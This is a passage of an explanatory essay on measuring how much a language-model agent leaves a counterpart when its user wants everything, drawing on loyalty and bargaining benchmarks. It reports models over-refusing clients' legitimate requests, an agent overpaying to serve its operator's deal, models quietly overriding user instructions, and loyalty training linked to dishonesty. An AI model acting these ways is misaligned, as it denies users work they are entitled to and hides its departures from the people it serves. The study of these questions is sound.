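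GPT-4o may have cooperated because it didn't work out what the prompt required. It had to answer in at most 20 characters, and in each game its usual choices matched the first of two sample answers in the prompt. o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, mostly pursued points instead. The self-interested training may therefore have taught GPT-4o how to follow an instruction to maximize, since every training example showed the calculation. Testing all the versions with no stated goal and no sample answers would show whether their defaults differ.

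Retraining is also less precise than changing one word of a prompt. Fine-tuning on the 400 examples raised GPT-4o's score on a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) from 0.22 to 0.84, so it evidently changed much more than how the model plays games. The new behavior still depended on wording. The moral model accepted 49 percent of unequal splits when the prompt included what Lu and colleagues call identity cues, and 86 percent when it didn't.

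### Is the neutral choice the model's own?

In the Llama experiments, the word "selfish" changes the strength of certain features, and changing those features also changes how much the model gives when the word is absent. The model therefore uses at least some of the same features when it follows the instruction and when it chooses without it.

This doesn't show that giving 46.4 percent under the neutral prompt is Llama's own preference. Zhang and colleagues found the features by contrasting two instructions, so their steering vector reflects how the model responds to the words "generous" and "selfish". Adding it to a neutral prompt is rather like adding one of those words without changing the text. If giving then falls, we learn more about the instruction, but not why the model gave 46.4 percent without it. The model might have been predicting what users approve of, repeating published results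 or splitting the amount equally. The control vectors have the same limitation, because they also come from contrasting instructions.

A simple next step would be to switch the features off under the neutral prompt instead of pushing them in either direction. If Llama still gave about 46 percent, its default would seem to come from somewhere else. If giving changed a lot, the default would depend on those features, although the experimenter would have to check that switching off other features of similar strength didn't have the same effect.

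Finding features without using personas would be more informative. Researchers could collect many neutral wordings that lead the model to give different amounts, then look for internal differences that predict the gift. They could do this with a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to read some property from a model's internal state. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* compares linear probes with persona prompts and sparse autoencoders. The probe should also predict gifts under wordings that weren't used to fit it, or it may only be detecting particular phrases. If steering along the probe's direction changed neutral gifts, and that direction closely matched the generous–selfish vector, the evidence that defaults and instructions work through the same features would be much stronger.

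An experimenter could also give a model the same game before and after its assistant training. Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. OLMo 2 would be a good candidate, because Cook and colleagues note that its developer has released its training code and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The early version may not follow instructions reliably, so the experimenter would write the game as a passage for both versions to complete.

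If the model gave 28 percent on average before assistant training, as people do, and half afterward, assistant training would be the likely source of the even split. If it gave half both before and after, the even split probably came from the text it first learned to predict. Running all three instructions on both versions would also show whether assistant training changed the default, the effect of the instructions, or both.

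## Measuring and reporting the fairness floor

The fairness floor is the smallest share a model leaves the other player when its user wants everything. The floor matters because that player needs to know whether the model's even splits continue under such a user, whatever produces them. An average can't replace the floor, because even Llama's average of 22.1 percent under the selfish prompt may include many gifts of zero.

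### What to measure in each game

In a dictator game, the floor is the smallest percentage of the sum that the model gives away. The experimenter needs only this number because every dollar Daniel receives is one that Maria could have kept.

In the ultimatum game, the experimenter should report the model's lowest offer together with how often responders refuse it, because an offer of 10 dollars leaves Daniel with nothing if he refuses. Even then, the lowest offer may not be a fairness floor. With the invented acceptance rates used earlier, a model that cared only about Maria's earnings would offer 40 dollars however hard she pressed it. To find the floor, the experimenter can keep the wording of the game but add that Daniel is certain to accept any offer.

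When the model is the responder, a refusal can't count as a share left to the counterpart. If the model still turns down some offers after Maria has asked for the most money, the highest of those offers is worth reporting as a separate result.

In a common-pool game, the floor is the part of Maria's best amount that the model leaves for the others. In the four-player game where each member may take up to 30 tokens, Maria's best amount is 28.75 if the others take 11.5 each. A model that never takes more than 20 for her leaves about 30 percent of that amount. If the others take 25 each, her best amount is only 8.5. A model that takes 8 leaves 22 of the 30 tokens it could take, but leaving 21.5 of those is in Maria's own interest.

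When the pool regrows, taking less early can also increase a player's own total harvest, so the fairness floor should be measured in a known last round in which the remaining stock still has value.

### Refusals, errors and gifts that pay

Suppose a model gives Daniel 20 dollars in 60 of 100 runs and declines to divide the money in the other 40. An analyst who drops the refusals will report a floor of 20 dollars, although in those 40 cases Maria may divide the money herself and keep all of it. Counting each refusal as a gift of zero would also be misleading, because it treats a model that objected like one that complied. Refusals therefore need their own line in the results.

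Technical failures also differ from refusals. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) introduces PrincipalBench, a benchmark in which a model acts for a client while talking to someone whose interests conflict with the client's. Li and Shi discarded every conversation in which the model produced no turns, so that a failed connection wouldn't be counted as good behavior.

Errors matter more for a floor than for an average, because one mistaken answer can determine the lowest gift. If a model allocates 100 dollars to Daniel but reports Maria's share instead, it will appear to have given him nothing. The experimenter can check for such errors by asking for both amounts in some runs and repeating the wordings that produced the lowest gifts. Errors can also make a floor appear where none exists. Grok's contributions at zero risk may be an example, since they helped nobody.

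A model may even be mistaken about whom it represents. Li and Shi prompted models to treat the other party as an adversarial stranger. In 9 of 12 test conversations, the model refused its own client's reasonable requests, apparently because it had mistaken the client for the stranger. When the researchers labeled each message to show whom the model was addressing, this happened in only 3 of 12. If a model leaves Daniel half under heavy pressure, it is worth asking it in a separate conversation which of the two people it represents.

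A model's apparent generosity can also serve someone other than its principal. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a shopping agent that finds an item for 425 dollars but buys it for 450, because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller. The extra 25 dollars would look like generosity toward the seller. The prompt should therefore state that Daniel has no connection with the company that provides the model, and the experimenter should publish any system prompt that might favor him.

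### Increasing the pressure

A model that leaves 20 dollars after a polite request may leave nothing after an explicit order. The experimenter can test this by increasing the pressure in steps. The invented sentences below would go into the prompt about Maria and Daniel.

| Pressure | What the prompt adds |
|---|---|
| Goal stated | Maria asks you to choose the division that earns her the most money. |
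| Fairness ruled out | Maria asks you to give Daniel nothing, even if that seems unfair. |
| Higher stakes | Maria needs the full $100 to pay her rent today. |
| Repeated demands | After any gift above zero: "That is too much. Choose again." |
| Competition | Maria is comparing several assistants and will keep using the one that earns her the most. |

The experimenter should keep the stated goal present at every step and, ideally, test each of the other pressures alone before combining them. If the experimenter only adds pressures cumulatively, a gift that drops sharply at the fourth step could reflect that step alone or the combined effect of all four.

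Higher stakes can mean a larger sum or a greater need, and larger sums have had mixed effects. In Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum games, models kept a larger share of $10,000 than of $10, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. In dictator games, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.1 gave away a larger share of bigger sums. These results show how defaults change with the amount, but they don't show how a floor changes.

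When the reason given is greater need, such as Maria's rent being due, a model may decide that giving her everything is fair, without lowering its standard of fairness. Adding the same sentence about rent to the neutral prompt would show how much of the drop comes from her need. Giving Daniel an equally urgent bill would remove most of the ambiguity.

Repeated demands give the model several chances to give nothing. If it gives nothing 5 percent of the time whatever Maria says, there is about a 23 percent chance that it will do so at least once in five attempts. The experimenter therefore needs a comparison in which Maria asks for another answer without complaining about the last one.

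Li and Shi connect giving in under pressure with sycophancy, the tendency of trained assistants to defer to whoever is speaking to them. In their conversations the pressure comes from the other party, while here it comes from the client. If the same tendency is at work, Maria's complaints should lower the gift and Daniel's pleas should raise it. A model with a firm standard of its own would change the gift little in either case.

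The competition prompt gives Maria a reason to want more and also threatens the model with replacement. A version in which she competes with a colleague to bring home the most money would remove the threat while keeping her reason to want more.

### Why a floor holds only for the pressures tried

A floor is the lowest result over a set of prompts, so adding a prompt can lower it but never raise it. If the smallest gift in a study is 20 dollars, the smallest gift across all possible prompts is 20 dollars or less. Observing more gifts above zero therefore can't prove that a floor above zero exists under all conditions, but a single well-confirmed gift of zero rules one out under the conditions in which it occurred.

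Results on PrincipalBench varied considerably with the source of the pressure and the test items. A small model that Li and Shi retrained failed its client in 33 of 108 cases when Claude Sonnet played the other party, 38 when GPT-5 did and 49 when Gemini 3 Flash did. GPT-5's own failure rate rose from 71 percent on the main items to 93 percent on a fresh set. Li and Shi also expect people to find kinds of pressure that their scripted opponents miss.

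Papers should therefore report a fairness floor with the conditions under which it was measured, as in "at least 10 dollars of 100 when the user states the goal once." No experiment of this kind supports the claim that a model "always leaves something."

### Four statistics and a confidence bound

Suppose an experimenter writes ten wordings of Maria's request and runs each ten times. Under nine of the wordings, the model always gives Daniel 30 dollars. Under the tenth, it gives him nothing six times and 30 dollars four times. The table summarizes the 100 gifts.

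| Statistic | Result |
|---|---|
| Average gift | $28.20 |
| Smallest gift | $0 |
| 5th percentile (the fifth-lowest gift) | $0 |
| Runs below $10 | 6% |
| Runs below $10 under the worst wording | 60% |

The problem barely changes the average. It does show up in the smallest gift, but the minimum tends to fall as the number of runs grows, so it isn't comparable between a study with 50 runs and one with 5,000. A low percentile doesn't tend to fall in this way, though it can miss rare events. For example, if the tenth wording had produced four zeros instead of six, the 5th percentile would have been 30 dollars.

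Reporting the share of **breaches**, runs in which the counterpart gets less than a set threshold, would have revealed those four zeros. The experimenter should choose the threshold before seeing the results, because afterward it is easy to pick one that the model just clears. Counting breaches separately for each wording shows whether they are scattered or, as here, all come from one wording. The full distribution for each wording belongs in an appendix or a public file, since summary statistics leave out some detail.

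Now suppose there is no breach in 100 runs. The true breach rate could still be above zero. If each run independently has a probability p of a breach, then:

> chance of no breach in 100 runs = (1 − p)^100

The chance of seeing no breaches is 5 percent when the breach rate p is about 0.03. At any higher rate, the experimenter would have seen at least one breach more than 95 percent of the time. Observing none therefore puts an upper limit of about 3 percent on the breach rate, with 95 percent confidence.

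The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If they consist of ten wordings with ten near-identical repetitions each, the experimenter has effectively observed ten cases. Using 10 instead of 100 in the calculation gives a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26 percent. Repeating each wording a thousand times would barely lower the bound.

Most experiments fall between these extremes. A common way to approximate the effective number of independent runs is to divide the total number of runs by 1 + (R − 1)ρ, where R is the number of runs per wording and ρ is the share of the variance that comes from differences between wordings. In the earlier example, the standard deviation was 10 dollars between wordings and 5 dollars within them, so ρ is 100/125, or 0.8. One hundred runs then carry about as much information as 12 independent ones, and the bound is about 22 percent. This is only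 a rough guide, because ρ for the size of the gifts may differ from ρ for breaches.

The money is better spent on new wordings than on repetitions. One hundred sufficiently different wordings, each run once without a breach, would bring the bound back to about 3 percent at the same cost. Lowering it to 1 percent would take 299 wordings. Some repetition is still useful for finding out whether a breach under a particular wording is rare or typical.

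Even the 3 percent bound applies only to users whose requests resemble the sampled wordings, not to users who search for a wording that produces a breach. A low breach rate also gives little protection against someone who can keep starting new conversations. At 3 percent per attempt, 20 independent attempts have a 46 percent chance of producing at least one breach.

Running the whole set of prompts only once can also mislead. In one round of PrincipalBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed its client in 14 to 19 percent of cases, depending on the system prompt. Its average failure rate over five rounds was 5.5 percent.

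### A reporting table

The next table shows what a complete report might contain for a dictator game with 100 dollars. The model and all its results are invented. The percentages of runs exclude refusals, and the threshold for a breach is 10 dollars.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, the service that ran it and the dates of the runs |
| Prompts | Full system prompt and all 100 wordings, with three runs of each per condition |
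| Beneficiary | Maria, a fictional user; no real money |
| Reasoning setting | On, with the same effort setting throughout; median of 300 reasoning tokens under the neutral instruction and 700 with the goal stated |
| Neutral result | Average gift $47; 5th percentile $40 |
| Fair result | Average gift $50; 5th percentile $50 |
| Floor with the goal stated | 5th percentile $10; breaches in 3% of runs; worst wording, three breaches in three runs |
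| Floor with fairness ruled out | 5th percentile $0; breaches in 62% of runs; worst wording, three breaches in three runs |
| Refusals | None under the neutral and fair instructions; 1% with the goal stated; 9% with fairness ruled out |
| Cost to the principal | Average of $21 with the goal stated and $7 with fairness ruled out |

This model usually leaves Daniel at least 10 dollars when Maria only states her goal, but usually leaves him less when she rules fairness out. It may have interpreted the first request as "as much as is decent." Someone who read only the line for the stated goal would conclude that the model has a fairly solid floor that fails under one wording.

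Naming the service matters because the same model can behave differently when accessed through different services. Li and Shi left GPT-5 nano out of their comparison because its results on the same items differed by more than 70 percentage points between two services.

In a dictator game, the cost to the principal is the gift. In an ultimatum game, it is the expected earnings from the best offer minus those from the offer the model made, so an offer that is too low can also cost Maria money. In a common-pool game, the cost to Maria can differ greatly from the benefit to the others. If the others take 11.5 tokens each and the model takes 20 for Maria instead of 28.75, she earns about 1.9 less, while the other three together earn about 7.5 more.

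### The case for loyalty

A high floor helps Daniel and, in a dictator game, hurts Maria by the same amount. Whether a model should have one therefore depends on what it owes each of them.

Under the legal duty of loyalty, as Riedl and Desai explain it, everything a human agent does within the relationship must be for the principal's benefit. They imagine an AI agent that has to buy a phonograph for under 500 dollars and passes over the cheapest seller because another has promised to help end animal cruelty. The purchase is within budget, but the agent has spent the user's money on its own values, which would breach the duty if a human agent did it. Riedl and Desai conclude that developers should train agents to be loyal to the principal except where that would break the law.

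No law normally requires Maria to share a windfall with a stranger like Daniel, so by that standard a model that gives him 20 dollars after she told it not to has wronged her. Agency law does protect third parties' ability to rely on agreements, for example by letting them hold the principal to a deal that an authorized agent made, but it doesn't protect the size of Daniel's share.

The legal argument is weaker against generous defaults. A human agent also has implied authority to do what they reasonably believe the principal wants. If Maria only asks the model to choose the division, an even split may be a reasonable guess, since many people would give something. Riedl and Desai also warn against treating software as a human agent, who can face penalties for disloyalty. They were writing about online commerce, where the principal's aims are usually clearer than in a game about sharing.

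There is also a commercial argument for loyalty. The Becker Friedman Institute warns in its summary that models that give up potential gains are poor choices for businesses that want to maximize profits. This warning applies more strongly to a gift that the client has ruled out and the counterpart couldn't refuse than to an offer meant to avoid refusal, which is at least an attempt to serve the client.

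### The case for the other person

Daniel didn't choose the model and can't refuse its decision. In ordinary life, he is partly protected because human agents are reluctant to do things they consider shabby. Results from Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues on dishonest instructions suggest that language models may remove that protection. If the law is the only limit on a model's loyalty to its user, Daniel has no protection against anything the law allows.

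A single greedy agent affects a few people, but one model may act for millions of clients, and its floor would then influence how much their counterparts can expect. This scale strengthens the argument for a fairness floor. However, Daniel has only a weak claim to a share of the 100 dollars, because the money is unearned and he is no worse off than before if Maria keeps it all.

The argument is stronger for a common pool, where heavy extraction reduces what others earn from their own choices. In the four-player example, the model's restraint gained the other players about four times what it cost Maria. A floor that prevents a large loss at a small cost is much easier to justify than one that moves a dollar from Maria to Daniel. For the same reason, a floor measured in a dictator game is poor evidence of how a model will treat people it could harm.

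### What the public considers appropriate

In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Paweł Niszczota and Elia Antoniou asked 1,153 people in the United Kingdom to rate every whole-pound division of 10 pounds in a dictator game, from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). Half the participants rated the choices of a person, and the others rated those of a language model to which a person had delegated the decision. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer, so the ratings measure what people believe others approve of.

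An even split got the highest rating in both groups. But people rated 8 of the 11 divisions lower when the model made them, including every division that left the recipient with less than half. The difference was largest for a gift of 4 pounds, at 0.21 points, and was 0.10 points for a gift of nothing.

These results suggest that people hold models to a somewhat higher standard, but part of the difference may be a dislike of letting a model decide at all. Even an equal split, which is not stingy, scored 0.20 points lower when it came from a model.

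In a second experiment, 1,505 people in the United States rated how appropriate it was to refuse each offer in an ultimatum game. They rated refusing a low offer about equally appropriate whether a person or a model had made it. They rated refusing an offer of more than half as 0.12 to 0.17 points more appropriate when it came from a model. Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people don't want models to be ungenerous, or so generous that they are unfair to the person they represent. Participants also had no particular objection to a model refusing an offer on someone's behalf.

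The researchers varied who made the decision but not what the client had asked for. The ratings therefore support an even split as a default, but they don't show whether people would still want one after Maria had told the model to leave Daniel nothing. Adding her three instructions to the descriptions would show that. Saying where the money came from would also help, because Niszczota and Antoniou note that people may see the recipient as less deserving when the divider worked for the money.

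### What developers ask of their models

In the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic ranks ethical behavior above helpfulness and asks Claude to care about the wellbeing of people who aren't its principals. It also asks Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions about things "within their own life and purview." In one of the constitution's examples, a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with. Claude may voice its concerns but should still try to fix it the user's way.

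If the 100 dollars are Maria's, this example supports obeying her and perhaps mentioning Daniel. If the money belongs to both of them, how to divide it is not only her decision, and concern for others carries more weight. Most dictator prompts, including the one about Maria and Daniel, don't establish who owns the money.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists five values in the new version: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI regards the first as the foundation of the rest. The revision also includes principles for following relevant social norms, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). An even split is a strong norm in the dictator game, so following social norms could conflict with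 faithfulness to the user's intent when Maria asks for everything.

Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives an example close to a bargaining problem. A user tells ChatGPT to get a 150-dollar airline fee canceled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travelers. ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family, so it has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. The rule protects the airline from lies but still lets ChatGPT try hard to avoid the fee, so it restricts the model's bargaining methods without limiting how much it may win.

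The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI has made controlling side effects a user-level principle, so a user can explicitly override it. If a smaller share for Daniel counts as a side effect, Maria's order would settle the matter. thezvi also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance for hard cases. The fee example also has an obvious answer, since few people would defend the lie, but it is harder to decide how much to leave a stranger who has no claim on the money.

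Both companies acknowledge that their models don't fully behave as these documents intend. A measured floor can show whether a model's behavior is compatible with the values in the documents, but not which of those values produced the floor.

Whether the model acts openly matters as much as how much it gives. If Maria asks for everything and the model quietly gives Daniel 20 dollars, she loses money without a chance to object. If it tells her that it won't leave him with nothing, she can divide the money herself or use another assistant. Telling her is easier to reconcile with loyalty and with both companies' emphasis on honesty, even though Daniel may still end up with nothing. A report on a fairness floor should therefore record how often the model told its principal that it was departing from instructions.

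### Loyalty training and excessive refusal

A developer who dislikes a model's floor may try to train it away or raise it. PrincipalBench suggests that either attempt could have side effects. In this benchmark, a model fails its client if it reveals private information, such as the lowest price she would accept, or gives in to the other party's demands. It also fails if it refuses her reasonable requests, such as summarizing her notes.

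Nine of the 13 models that Li and Shi tested failed in less than 20 percent of cases, and GLM-4.6 failed in 46 percent. GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B failed in 54 to 75 percent, almost entirely by refusing too much. These three models leaked information in only 3 percent of conversations, compared with 12 percent for the nine that failed least. A benchmark that counted only leaks would therefore have ranked these three as the most loyal, even though their refusals made them the least useful.

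Instructions to be loyal helped some models and hurt others. In a single round, the prompt about adversarial strangers cut Qwen3-32B's failure rate from 25 to 12 percent but raised GPT-5 mini's from 44 to 76 percent. Li and Shi also retrained small models and found none that both leaked little and rarely refused. They believe that the trade-off is structural. (Li works at Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate bills.)

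Other training results make a strict limit less likely. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models against a simulated opponent that tried to infer the client's private information. For their 8-billion-parameter models, leakage per response fell by 31 to 44 percentage points, and the score for advancing the client's task rose by up to 11 points. That score doesn't directly measure over-refusal, but a model that refused everything would be very unlikely to improve it.

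Training for loyalty can also affect honesty. Li and Shi cite the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, where Anthropic found that training the previous version, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents had contributed to dishonest behavior. Opus 4.8, which didn't have that training, was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

The measures in both loyalty studies cover information, decisions and refusals, but not how much money a model leaves to the other side. Loyalty training might lower the fairness floor, or leave it unchanged and only make the model more discreet. To find out, a developer could run the dictator prompts at every level of pressure before and after the training. Adding ordinary requests to bargain on a client's behalf would show whether a higher floor comes with more refusals to do legitimate work.
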